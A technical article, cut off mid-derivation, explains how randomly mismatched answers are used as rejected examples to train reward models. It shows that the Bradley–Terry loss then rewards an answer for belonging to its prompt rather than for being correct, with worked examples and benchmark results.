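# Randomly mismatched negatives in reward model training: what they teach and what they cannot

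## Reward models and the pairs they learn from

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that scores the answer as a reply to the prompt. Developers usually make one by adapting a language model, and they train it on judgements about which answers are better. They then use its scores either to pick among another language model's answers or to train that other model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements cost money because people have to read the answers. Developers can save some of that money by pairing an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different, randomly drawn prompt, and labelling the second as worse without asking a person to judge. What a reward model can learn from such a pair depends on the training loss and on the kind of answers it later has to tell apart.

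To turn a language model into a reward model, developers usually keep the body of the model and add a small linear layer, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment of the text) into a single number, the score. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The model reads the prompt and the answer together as one text, but the design doesn't require the score to depend on the prompt. A model could score the answer alone, as good or bad prose, so the training data has to prevent this.

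In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt such as "How many days does February have in a leap year?", the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. This doesn't change the language model's weights, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores to update them. The language model (the "policy") writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started.

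### The Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For the leap-year prompt, the chosen answer might be "29 days" and the rejected one "28 days".

The standard way of turning such comparisons into scores goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They gave each item a positive strength, and took the probability that one item beats another to be its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e raised to the item's score r, that share depends only on the difference between the scores:

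```
P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = e^r(x,y⁺) / (e^r(x,y⁺) + e^r(x,y⁻))
                   = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The difference inside the last bracket is the margin. Suppose the model gives "29 days" a score of 3 and "28 days" a score of 1. The margin is 2, and the probability that "29 days" wins is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.12. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

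The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(margin), averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 0.69 for a margin of 0 and 2.13 for a margin of −2, so training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. This loss is still commonly used, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, takes it as its starting point.

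*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every answer has a true value, every annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 0.88 means that 88 out of 100 randomly drawn annotators would pick "29 days". This interpretation is a little strained for a question with a known answer, and it doesn't apply when nobody has compared the two answers. The loss still works in both cases because it needs only a label, however the developer obtained it. Lambert points out that pairs made from correct and incorrect solutions still train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

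### Adding a constant for each prompt changes nothing

Take any function f that depends on the prompt alone, and add f(x) to every score the model gives for prompt x. The margin becomes

```
[ r(x,y⁺) + f(x) ] − [ r(x,y⁻) + f(x) ] = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)
```

and since the loss depends on nothing else, it stays exactly the same. Scores of 103 and 101 for the two leap-year answers are as good as 3 and 1. A model that adds 100 to every answer about the calendar and subtracts 100 from every answer about cooking has the same training loss as a model that does neither.

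A developer who compares a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another, or throws out all answers below some fixed score, is relying on this prompt-dependent offset, which the training pairs do not determine.

The offset f(x) does no harm in the two main uses of a reward model. In best-of-N selection, every candidate gets the same f(x), so the same one wins. For reinforcement learning, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training a policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model, includes a proof that two reward functions which differ only by an f(x) have the same optimal policy when a penalty ties the policy to its starting point. The offset shifts the expected reward on prompt x by the same amount whatever answers the policy gives, so it cannot favour one policy over another. The proof does not show how easily a given training run reaches the optimum.

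The offset f(x) cancels only when both answers are scored under the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also study cross-prompt comparisons, in which a judge compares answers to two different prompts and each answer is scored with its own prompt. The margin then contains f(x₁) − f(x₂), which does not vanish, so the data give some information about how scores on different prompts relate. In a randomly mismatched pair, the rejected answer comes from elsewhere but is scored under the same prompt as the chosen one. If a developer uses a line from a recipe as the rejected answer to the leap-year question, the model scores that line as a reply to the leap-year question. Both answers therefore have the same x, and the offset cancels.

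### In use, the candidates all answer the same prompt

The loss compares answers to the same prompt, and the trained reward model is used to do the same. Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of the scores matters in use, because any scores that rank the answers as the true reward would are good enough for picking the best one. The answers that need ranking in use can still differ from those ranked in training.

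When a reward model is in use, the answers it scores come from a language model that has just read the prompt, so most of them are on topic. If a competent model answers the leap-year question sixteen times, most replies will contain "29". A few might say "28", or give the right number but claim that leap years come every four years without exception. A sentence about folding egg whites into batter will almost never appear. The reward model has to find the right answer, or the best one, among plausible candidates, and the case for or against mismatched negatives depends on whether they help it do this.

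Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *RewardBench 2* that gives an idea of what such candidates are like. They generated 16 answers per prompt for a range of tasks in mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following, and had 113 reward models choose among them. They first tried several strong language models as generators, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They settled on a weaker model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, whose answers varied more in quality and correctness. Off-topic answers were not a concern.

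Policies do sometimes give irrelevant answers. A weak model may lose track of a long conversation, and a policy in the middle of reinforcement learning can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. A reward model that cannot recognise an irrelevant answer cannot help in those cases, though they should be rare for a capable policy.

### Where rejected answers come from

The oldest source of pairs is human comparison, in which annotators read two or more answers to a prompt and say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, as Lambert recounts. The rejected answer in such a pair may be acceptable and merely less liked. People also disagree about which answer is better, which caps accuracy at 60 to 70 per cent on test sets drawn from earlier human preference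 data, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Many developers now use a language model as the judge. The Tulu 3 preference mixture, a public collection, has about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged.

When a question has a checkable answer, developers can sample many answers from a model and keep the wrong ones. Malik and colleagues collected wrong math solutions by drawing five answers from each of several models, taking the majority result as correct, and then verifying every item by hand. A cruder method is to pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's and assume the strong model's answer is better.

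Developers can also create rejected answers deliberately, by planting a bug in working code or instructing a language model to include a subtle factual error in its reply. Malik and colleagues compared such deliberate errors with errors that models had made unprompted, and found that reward models had more trouble catching the unprompted ones. Deliberate errors apparently contain cues that reward models can detect, so a high score on constructed pairs may overstate how well a reward model catches unprompted errors.

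Mismatched negatives are the cheapest of the constructed kind, since they require neither a judge nor a new answer. For the leap-year prompt, the material looks like this:

| Answer | Role | Relation to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "29 days" | chosen | correct |
| "28 days" | near miss | on topic and fluent, but wrong |
| "Fold the egg whites into the batter." | mismatched negative | a line from a recipe, written for another prompt |

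The near miss is a hard negative, one that the current model has trouble scoring below the correct answer. "28 days" would be correct for a nearly identical question about ordinary years, so a model must account for the words "leap year" to reject it. It can reject the line about egg whites just by detecting that the question isn't about food.

Wherever its training pairs come from, a reward model learns features that separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones in those pairs, and these may not be the features the developer had in mind. *Patterning in Practice* concerns a case of this in Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used public dataset in which surface cues predict which answer was chosen. Relying on such a cue is a shortcut, and because it works within the dataset, a low training loss does not reveal it.

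### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Developers therefore test reward models on separate pairs. The two benchmarks that matter most here both come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

| | RewardBench (2024) | RewardBench 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets and number of prompts | Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740), Reasoning (1,431); also Prior Sets, about 17,200 pairs from older test sets, at half weight | Factuality (475), Precise Instruction Following (160), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495), Ties (102) |
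| Answers per item | one chosen, one rejected | one chosen, three rejected, except in Ties |
| The model gets an item right if | the chosen answer outscores the rejected one | the chosen answer outscores all three rejected ones, except in Ties |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 50% | 25%, except in Ties |

Ties needs its own scoring rule because its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. Ai2 explains on the leaderboard that the score depends on whether the reward model rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. "Red" and "green" should get similar ratings, and "brown" should get a much lower one.

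In RewardBench, Chat and Chat Hard differ mainly in how far apart the two answers in each pair are. Chat largely pairs good answers with clearly weaker ones, while Chat Hard includes rejected answers that read well but respond to a slightly different instruction. One reward model in the paper by Lambert and colleagues, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, scored 99.4 per cent on Chat and 65.1 per cent on Chat Hard, where random guessing would score 50 per cent.

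The Focus subset is the closest RewardBench 2 comes to mismatched negatives, but the resemblance is loose. Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt slightly and used answers to the rewritten prompts as the rejected ones. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected answers are still about the bomb, but they cover its effects on international relations, its environmental damage, and changes in American public opinion. A randomly chosen answer, such as a recipe, would be far easier to reject. Even so, the best model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 98.4 per cent on Focus, against 66.3 per cent on Precise Instruction Following, where the rejected answers break an explicit constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". Across all six subsets, models averaged about 20 points less than on the first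 RewardBench, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry, in a database of AI measurements, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

These scores track performance in best-of-N selection. Over the 113 reward models in the sixteen-answer experiment, the correlation between the average score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of best-of-N selection was 0.87. The Factuality subset was the most predictive. Focus was among the less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to their choice of tasks, none of which directly tested for staying on the subject. The scores were much less predictive of performance with PPO. Bad reward models could be identified by their scores, but decent and good ones produced policies of about the same quality, and a reward model built on a different base model from the policy's often did worse than its score would suggest.

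The same paper also compares training data directly. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu mixture and on Skywork's pairs, starting from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The best Skywork-trained model scored 93.7 per cent on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, while the best Tulu-trained model scored 71.3 and 74.3. The two collections differ in size, prompts and the source of their labels, so the gap cannot be attributed to the rejected answers alone. But a model can clearly be good at detecting answers that miss the question and mediocre at detecting false ones, or the reverse, depending on the pairs it learned from.

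## How a mismatched negative is made

A mismatched negative is an answer to one prompt that a developer presents, unchanged, as a bad answer to another. Making one takes a set of prompts with answers and a random number generator:

```
start with   (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), ..., (x_N, y_N)
pick         an example i, then at random another example j ≠ i
treat        y_j as the rejected answer to x_i
```

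The rejected answer in a mismatched negative must come from a different example than the prompt, and it must be chosen without regard to what the texts say. In *RRM*, a paper on making reward models harder to exploit, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call an answer "contextual" to a prompt if the two come from the same example, and "non-contextual" otherwise. Because this definition depends only on where the answer came from, a non-contextual answer may happen to be a good reply. It is still a mismatched negative in that case, but its label is wrong.

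How closely the drawn answer relates to the prompt depends on the pool. If the pool contains general requests to an assistant, the leap-year question will usually be paired with something unrelated, such as a recipe. A draw from a pool of only calendar questions can produce "28 days" by chance.

### Rows, columns and whole batches

Take three prompts, each with its own answer, and write out every combination:

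| | "29 days" | "Fold the egg whites into the batter." | "Lima" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many days does February have in a leap year? | own answer | mismatched | mismatched |
| How do I make pancakes fluffier? | mismatched | own answer | mismatched |
| What is the capital of Peru? | mismatched | mismatched | own answer |

The usual method keeps the prompt and replaces the answer with one from a different prompt. For a prompt asking how many days February has in a leap year, "29 days" is the chosen answer and "Lima" is the rejected one. Best-of-N selection also compares answers to the same prompt.

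Liu and colleagues do this by shuffling. Their examples already hold a chosen and a rejected answer, and they shuffle the whole dataset twice, so that each prompt lines up with two other examples and therefore with four foreign answers. Setting each of the prompt's own two answers against each of the four gives eight new pairs for every pair that a person or a model has judged. (A random shuffle leaves one example in its old place on average, however large the dataset is, so the code should check for that.)

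A developer can also keep the answer and swap the prompt. The reward model then has to score "29 days" higher under the leap-year question than under the pancake question. Developers of reward models for robots swap instructions in the same way. Because the two scores now belong to different prompts, the prompt-dependent offset no longer cancels. If every prompt appears equally often with its own answer and with one from another prompt, raising a prompt's offset has no net benefit, so training tends to keep the offsets level. When Liu and colleagues move both answers of a pair to another prompt, they label the pair a tie because neither answer belongs there.

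The third recipe uses the whole table. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, score every prompt in a training batch with every answer in it. A batch of B examples gives B own answers, on the diagonal, and B(B−1) in-batch negatives everywhere else. That makes 6 negatives for the three prompts above, 56 for a batch of 8 and 992 for a batch of 32. The loss compares each diagonal entry with the rest of its row and averages the results:

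```
loss = average over i, and over all j ≠ i, of
       −log σ( r(x_i, y_i) − r(x_i, y_j) )
```

Fan and colleagues made their prompts and answers by cutting web text about mathematics into pieces of 1,536 tokens. They used the first 512 tokens of each piece as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the answer. They joined the documents into one long stream before cutting, and many pieces in a batch came from the same source text. Some of their negatives are therefore closer to hard negatives than truly random ones would be.

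### Wrong captions and random replies

The column swap helped to train image generators before anyone used it for language-model rewards. In *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a generator that turned captions into images and a discriminator that learned to tell those images from real ones. Early in training, the generated images looked so implausible that the discriminator could reject them without using the caption. Reed and colleagues therefore added a third kind of input, a real image with the wrong caption, which the discriminator had to score as fake even though its only fault was that it didn't fit the text. In the loss, wrong captions and generated images each got half the weight of the correct pairs.

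The main training sets held only birds or only flowers, so a random caption for a bird photograph described another bird, perhaps one with a differently coloured beak. Such a caption was a much closer mismatch than a recipe given as the answer to a calendar question. *Semantic Image Synthesis via Adversarial Learning* (2017) adopted the wrong-caption term, and *Inferring Semantic Layout for Hierarchical Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2018) reports that the term substantially improved generation from text and made training more stable.

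Dialogue researchers used the row swap to train a program to rate a chatbot's replies, because they had plenty of conversations but few ratings. In *RUBER*, Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) trained a network on about 1.45 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum, to score the real reply above a reply drawn at random from the same data. Their loss was max(0, Δ − margin), which is zero once the real reply leads by Δ. The network is effectively a reward model, and all its negatives were mismatched. On the replies of two chatbots, its scores correlated with human volunteers' ratings at 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.27 and 0.15 for BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference reply. The volunteers' agreement with one another averaged 0.49 and 0.47. The network's results are impressive for a model trained without any ratings, but chatbots in 2017 probably went off topic more often than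 current language models do, which would have made relevance a better guide to quality.

In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) trained a model, MaUdE, to reject random replies from other conversations, real replies with words dropped, repeated or shuffled, and replies generated by a chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 1, MaUdE scored the real reply 0.87 higher than one with repeated words and 0.73 higher than one with shuffled words, but only 0.29 higher than a random reply. The random reply was the hardest of the three to reject, perhaps because it is good English and, in small talk, may nearly fit.

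### What makes the label free, and what it assumes

A developer who draws "Lima" for the leap-year prompt can mark it as the rejected answer without reading either text, because the dataset records where each answer came from. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) took 727 million exchanges from Reddit and drew an equal number of random replies, far more than any team of annotators could judge.

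The saving is smaller if the alternative is a language model judge. Fan and colleagues estimated that ten public preference collections, with about 849,000 pairs in total, would cost roughly $3,700 for writing the answers and $1,980 for judging them at GPT-4o's prices, or about two thirds of a cent per pair combined.

Mismatched pairs also take computing time. A reward model reads the prompt and the answer as one text, so pairing every prompt with every answer in a batch of 32 requires 1,024 scores. Document search models avoid this by encoding queries and documents separately and reusing the encodings, which is why *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) describes in-batch negatives as computationally efficient. Fan and colleagues cut the batch to 8 for their largest model, partly because of the extra computation and partly because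 larger batches helped it little.

The free label assumes that the prompt's own answer is better than the foreign one. This is usually true because only the prompt's own answer was written for that prompt. Liu and colleagues extend the assumption to answers that lost a human comparison, reasoning that a language model usually wrote them for that prompt and that they should still be acceptable. For example, "28 days" loses to "29 days" in the original pair but wins against "Lima" in a new one, which seems right. But if the prompt asks for help with a burglary and the losing answer gives that help, the rule marks it as better than an unrelated line about egg whites, even though many people would prefer the unrelated line.

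### Other kinds of bad answer

Several other cheap negatives resemble this one. For the leap-year prompt they might look as follows:

| Rejected answer | Origin | Why the developer marks it as worse |
|---|---|---|
| "Lima" | another prompt, drawn at random | it belongs to the other prompt |
| "28 days" | a weaker model's reply to this prompt | a stronger model wrote the chosen answer |
| "February has" | a reply to this prompt, cut short | the text is damaged |
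| "365 days" | a prompt about the length of an ordinary year, picked for its similarity | it answers a different question |

A weaker model's reply is normally on topic and could easily be the correct "29 days" too, in which case the only basis for labeling it worse is that a weaker model wrote it. A truncated or scrambled reply has its fault inside the text, where a reward model can often detect it without the prompt. A mismatched reply such as "Lima" has no fault in its text, and one can see that it is wrong only by looking at the question.

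A negative can also combine corruption with random drawing. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, blanked out parts of a real reply and had a language model fill the gaps to suit a different, randomly chosen conversation. A guest's remark about enjoying a hotel stay became one about enjoying "the marriage". The result is not a mismatched negative, because most of the words still come from a reply to the original conversation.

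Answers to prompts chosen for their similarity to the original, like those in RewardBench 2's Focus subset, are hard negatives. Other negatives fall between these and randomly drawn answers. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes SSREM, a dialogue metric whose negatives vary in how similar they are to the real reply, depending on who said them. Only the least similar kind, a reply from a random other speaker, is close to a random draw.

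### Refusals, stock replies and shared answers

Some answers suit many prompts, so a mismatched answer can be wrongly labeled as bad. For example, "I can't help with that" may come from a prompt about breaking into a house. It is correctly labeled as a bad reply to the leap-year question, but it is a fine reply to a prompt about stealing a car, so labeling it bad there creates a false negative.

"It depends" is a less clear case. As a randomly drawn negative for "Should I rent or buy?", it would count as a false negative because it is an acceptable, if lazy, reply. But the prompt's own answer is probably more useful, and the Bradley–Terry loss only requires the two to be in the right order. The pair teaches the wrong order when "It depends" is the prompt's own answer and the randomly drawn negative is a careful discussion of renting and buying.

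Two prompts can also share an answer. "How many days did February have in 2024?" has the answer "29 days", and if it is in the same batch as the leap-year question, the chosen and rejected answers are the same text. Both get the same score, so the margin is 0 whatever the model's weights are. The pair adds a constant 0.69 to the loss and has no effect on training. If the second answer is "29" instead, the two scores can differ, and the model learns to prefer one wording for no good reason. MaUdE's loss instead trains the score of a real reply towards 1 and that of a negative towards 0, so even identical texts would pull the score in both directions.

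Developers can filter out some of these cases. Sai and colleagues skipped short replies when they drew negatives, because a short reply may fit any conversation. They also removed many repeated conversations from their source data, including some that differed only in spelling or in whether numbers appeared as digits or words. This cut the data from about 13,000 conversations to about 11,000. It is harder to detect when two differently worded answers are both acceptable, and paying a judge to look for such pairs would reduce the saving.

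### How many labels are wrong

Let f be the share of other prompts' outputs that would also suit a given prompt. In a batch of B prompts, each prompt is paired with the other B−1 prompts' outputs as negatives, so it gets f(B−1) false negatives on average. With f = 0.01 and B = 32, that is 0.01 × 31, or about 0.3. If the draws are independent, about 27 per cent of prompts get at least one false negative. The whole batch has about 10 false negatives among its 992 negatives.

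| False negatives per prompt | B = 8 | B = 32 | B = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| f = 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 6.35 |

A larger batch contains more false negatives, but their share of the negatives stays at f. Fan and colleagues average their loss over all the negatives, so wrong labels make up the same fraction of the comparisons at every batch size.

Dialogue data give some support to the higher value of f in the table. Annotators for Sai and colleagues checked 500 random replies and confirmed 95 per cent as irrelevant, even though short replies had already been removed. A random reply is more likely to fit in small talk, where many replies suit the same remark. For long answers to specific requests, f should be lower, though 0.01 is only a guess.

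It isn't clear how much harm false negatives do. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) reports that a dialogue ranker's results levelled off or got worse as more sampled negatives were added to its training. False negatives might explain this, but the same happened with adversarial negatives, so random sampling can't be the whole cause.

False negatives can also be concentrated on one kind of prompt even when the average f is low. Suppose one prompt in ten calls for a refusal, any refusal would suit any of those prompts, and no other answers are interchangeable. The average f is then only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but all the false negatives fall on the prompts that need refusing. In a batch of 32, each of those prompts is paired with about three other refusals marked as wrong. A developer who expects this can exclude refusals from the negatives for those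 prompts and keep them for the rest, where "I can't help with that" is a bad answer.

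## What the training loss rewards: belonging to the prompt, not being right

Even with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it perfectly, training on mismatched pairs would produce scores that measure how much more common an answer is under its own prompt than in the data as a whole. The right answer usually scores high, but so does a wrong answer that occurs only with that prompt. This limits what mismatched pairs can teach more than false negatives do.

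### The score that minimises the loss

Let p(y|x) be the share of answer y among the answers to prompt x, and p(y) its share among all answers in the data. The chosen answer is a draw from p(y|x). A randomly mismatched answer is nearly a draw from p(y), because leaving out the prompt's own example makes little difference in a large dataset.

Now take one prompt x and two answers, a and b. Training pairs can contain them in either order, with these probabilities:

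```
a chosen, b rejected:    p(a|x) · p(b)
b chosen, a rejected:    p(b|x) · p(a)
```

The Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs is lowest when the model's probability that a beats b equals the actual share of the pairs in which a is the chosen answer. The model's odds for a against b are e raised to the margin, so the margin has to satisfy

```
e^( r(x,a) − r(x,b) )  =  p(a|x) · p(b) / ( p(b|x) · p(a) )

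r(x,a) − r(x,b)  =  [ log p(a|x) − log p(a) ] − [ log p(b|x) − log p(b) ]
```

A single scoring function meets this condition for every pair of answers at once:

```
r(x,y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y) + c(x)
```

The last term is the prompt-dependent offset again. The rest is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and answer, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the prompt raises the answer's frequency. It is 0 for an answer that is as common under this prompt as across all prompts, and log 2, or about 0.69, for one that is twice as common. An answer's truth and quality affect this value only by changing these frequencies.

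The general result is older than reward models. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed learning a probability distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. In their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), they proved that the best classifier computes the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, extended the theory to data with an input, such as a prompt, and to a loss that ranks the true output above K noise samples. With K = 1, their ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.

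Using more negatives per prompt does not change the optimum of the loss, though a larger batch may help a reward model reach it sooner. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, a loss for picking out one true sample from a set with N − 1 random ones, and showed that its optimum is the same ratio for every N.

The offset also remains in InfoNCE, which determines the ratio only up to a constant factor, as *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a setting where the offset causes trouble. An agent chooses between actions, and the action is part of the input, where a prompt would be. Each action can have its own offset, so the highest-scoring action may not be the one most likely to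 reach the goal. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because its candidates share a prompt and therefore have the same offset.

### What the pairs do enforce

Mismatched pairs force the reward model to use the prompt. The chosen and rejected answers are drawn from the same pool, so over the whole dataset each answer is rejected as often as it is chosen. A prompt-blind reward model, whose score depends on the answer but hardly on the prompt, therefore cannot get its average loss below 0.69, the loss from giving both answers equal probability.

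Ordinary preference pairs lack this property. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, note that most answers appear in only one pair, so a model can lower its loss by scoring the answers and ignoring the prompts. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, on two of its training datasets after replacing the prompts with others from the same data. The margins between the answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. Much of this model's preference between two answers evidently had little to do with the prompt. The best argument for training on mismatched pairs is that it directly penalises ignoring the prompt. But a model that uses the prompt may not use it to check whether the answer is true.

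### An answer that is right nine times in ten

Suppose the data contain only two prompts, which are equally common and share no answers. People answer the leap-year question with "29 days" 90 per cent of the time and "28 days" 10 per cent. They answer the question about Peru's capital with "Lima" 90 per cent of the time and "Cusco" 10 per cent.

| Answer to the leap-year prompt | Share under this prompt | Share of all answers | Ratio | Optimal score, before the offset |
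|---|---|---|---|---|
| "29 days" | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| "28 days" | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| "Lima" | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | −∞ |
| "Cusco" | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −∞ |

The optimal model rejects both cities with complete confidence and scores the right and wrong numbers of days equally. Among the pairs for the leap-year prompt, "29 days" is chosen and "28 days" rejected in 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.45, also 4.5 per cent. The right answer is nine times as common as the wrong one among both the chosen and the rejected answers, so preferring it does not reduce the training loss.

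This count includes draws in which the random answer comes from another copy of the same prompt. A developer can exclude those draws, but then "29 days" and "28 days" never appear together in a training pair. Minimizing the loss no longer requires the model to score them equally, but it still gives the model no reason to score the right one higher.

Now the chosen answers stay the same and only the negatives change. For the leap-year prompt, a new sampler returns "29 days" half the time and "28 days" the other half. The right answer beats the wrong one in 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, of the pairs and loses to it in 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. In the remaining half, both answers are the same. The optimal margin is now log 9, about 2.2, and the model gives "29 days" a 90 per cent chance of beating "28 days".

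The new sampler needed no information about which answer was right, and half of its negatives were correct answers. The margin of 2.2 comes entirely from people usually answering this question correctly. If 90 per cent of them had written "28 days", the same procedure would have put "28 days" ahead by 2.2. Better negatives let the model learn which answer is more common under the prompt, but how common an answer is is a good guide to the truth only when most of the chosen answers are true.

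Sun and colleagues prove that if annotators' choices follow a true reward, a neural network trained on enough human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss converges to that reward, up to a constant. With mismatched pairs, the label depends instead on which prompt the answer came from, so the same loss recovers the pointwise mutual information between prompt and answer.

### Where else the wrong answer occurs

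The two-prompt example may look contrived because neither wrong answer belongs anywhere else. In a realistic dataset, the treatment of a wrong answer depends on where it occurs. Take 10,000 equally common prompts, one of them the leap-year question:

| Where the wrong answer occurs | Example | Effect of the loss at its optimum |
|---|---|---|
| only with this prompt | "28 days", if no other prompt has this answer | scores as high as the right answer |
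| as the right answer to another prompt | "28 days", if the data include a question about ordinary years | scores lower than the right answer |
| nowhere in the data | "29 days, except in years divisible by 400" | none |

If an answer occurs only with the leap-year prompt, its share of the answers to that prompt is exactly 10,000 times its share of all answers, whether people give it 90 per cent of the time or 1 per cent. True and false answers of this kind therefore get the same score, log 10,000, or about 9.2.

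Adding a question about ordinary years, which people always answer with "28 days", changes this. "29 days" still scores 9.2. But "28 days" now makes up 1.1 of every 10,000 answers, 0.1 from the leap-year prompt and 1 from the new one, so its ratio falls to about 909 and its score to 6.8. The right answer now scores higher by log 11, or 2.4. In principle, then, random negatives can teach a fine distinction if the dataset contains another question whose correct answer is the mistake people make on this one.

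In practice, the useful comparison is rare. Suppose each of the 10,000 prompts has one answer, and only the question about ordinary years has the answer "28 days". A randomly drawn answer for the leap-year prompt then has a 1 in 9,999 chance of being "28 days".

| Batch size | Random negatives per prompt in one pass through the data | Chance that "28 days" is among them | Average number of passes per such comparison |
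|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.01% | about 10,000 |
| 32 | 31 | 0.31% | about 320 |
| 128 | 127 | 1.27% | about 79 |

Developers usually train reward models for one pass or a few, so most prompts would never be paired with their sister question's answer, and learning the distinction therefore lowers the loss very little. In the example with the 90 per cent and 10 per cent shares, a model that moves from scoring the two answers equally to the optimal lead of 2.4 lowers its average loss on the leap-year prompt by about 0.00004. Many mistakes also have no sister question. It is hard to think of a prompt to which an invented citation or a proof with a missing step would be the right reply.

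Wrong answers that never occur in the data are probably the most important group, because long answers almost never repeat word for word. The remark about years divisible by 400 is false (those are leap years), but no training pair contains it, so the loss is the same whatever score the model gives it. Gutmann and Hyvärinen likewise conclude from their theorem that a distribution cannot be inferred where there are no noise samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) has a related theorem, that a policy trained directly on preference pairs gets no signal to move towards a good answer that is absent from those pairs. In both cases, how the network handles an absent answer depends on how it generalises from the answers it trained on.

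### Common answers lose

An answer that suits many prompts makes up a large share of the pool, so the term −log p(y) adds less to its score. Suppose "It depends" makes up 5 per cent of all answers and half of the answers to "Should I rent or buy?" It is ten times as common under that prompt as in the pool overall, so it scores log 10, or 2.3. Any answer that occurs only with that prompt scores 9.2, even a foolish one that only one person gave.

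This penalty is useful against a policy that answers everything with "It depends", but it applies equally to correct stock answers, and refusals are the worrying case. Suppose again that one prompt in ten calls for a refusal, and that nearly all of those prompts have the same refusal text. Under a prompt about burgling a house, 99 per cent of the answers are that refusal and 1 per cent are detailed instructions that occur nowhere else. The refusal is 9.9 times as common here as in the whole pool and scores 2.3, while the instructions score 9.2. An optimal reward model would give the instructions a 99.9 per cent chance of beating the refusal, although people refused 99 times out of 100. Keeping refusals out of the negatives for such prompts would prevent this, but the developer would have to be able to identify both the refusals and the prompts that call for them.

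The same reasoning applies to models that never produce an explicit score. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) describes a method for training a model to write reports on medical images. For each image, the rejected answer is a different report from the same batch. The method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the reward score with a scaled log-ratio of the new model's probability to the starting model's. At the optimum, that scaled log-ratio has to match the pointwise mutual information. If a standard all-clear report made up half of the data, it could score at most log 2, or about 0.7, even for a healthy patient, while a report that occurs with only one image in 10,000 would score 9.2 for that image. This should discourage boilerplate, which is a real fault in generated reports, but it should also discourage it for healthy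 patients, for whom it is accurate.

### The score depends on the negatives

Nothing in the derivation requires the negatives to come from the whole pool. If a developer draws them from any other distribution q(y|x), the same steps give

```
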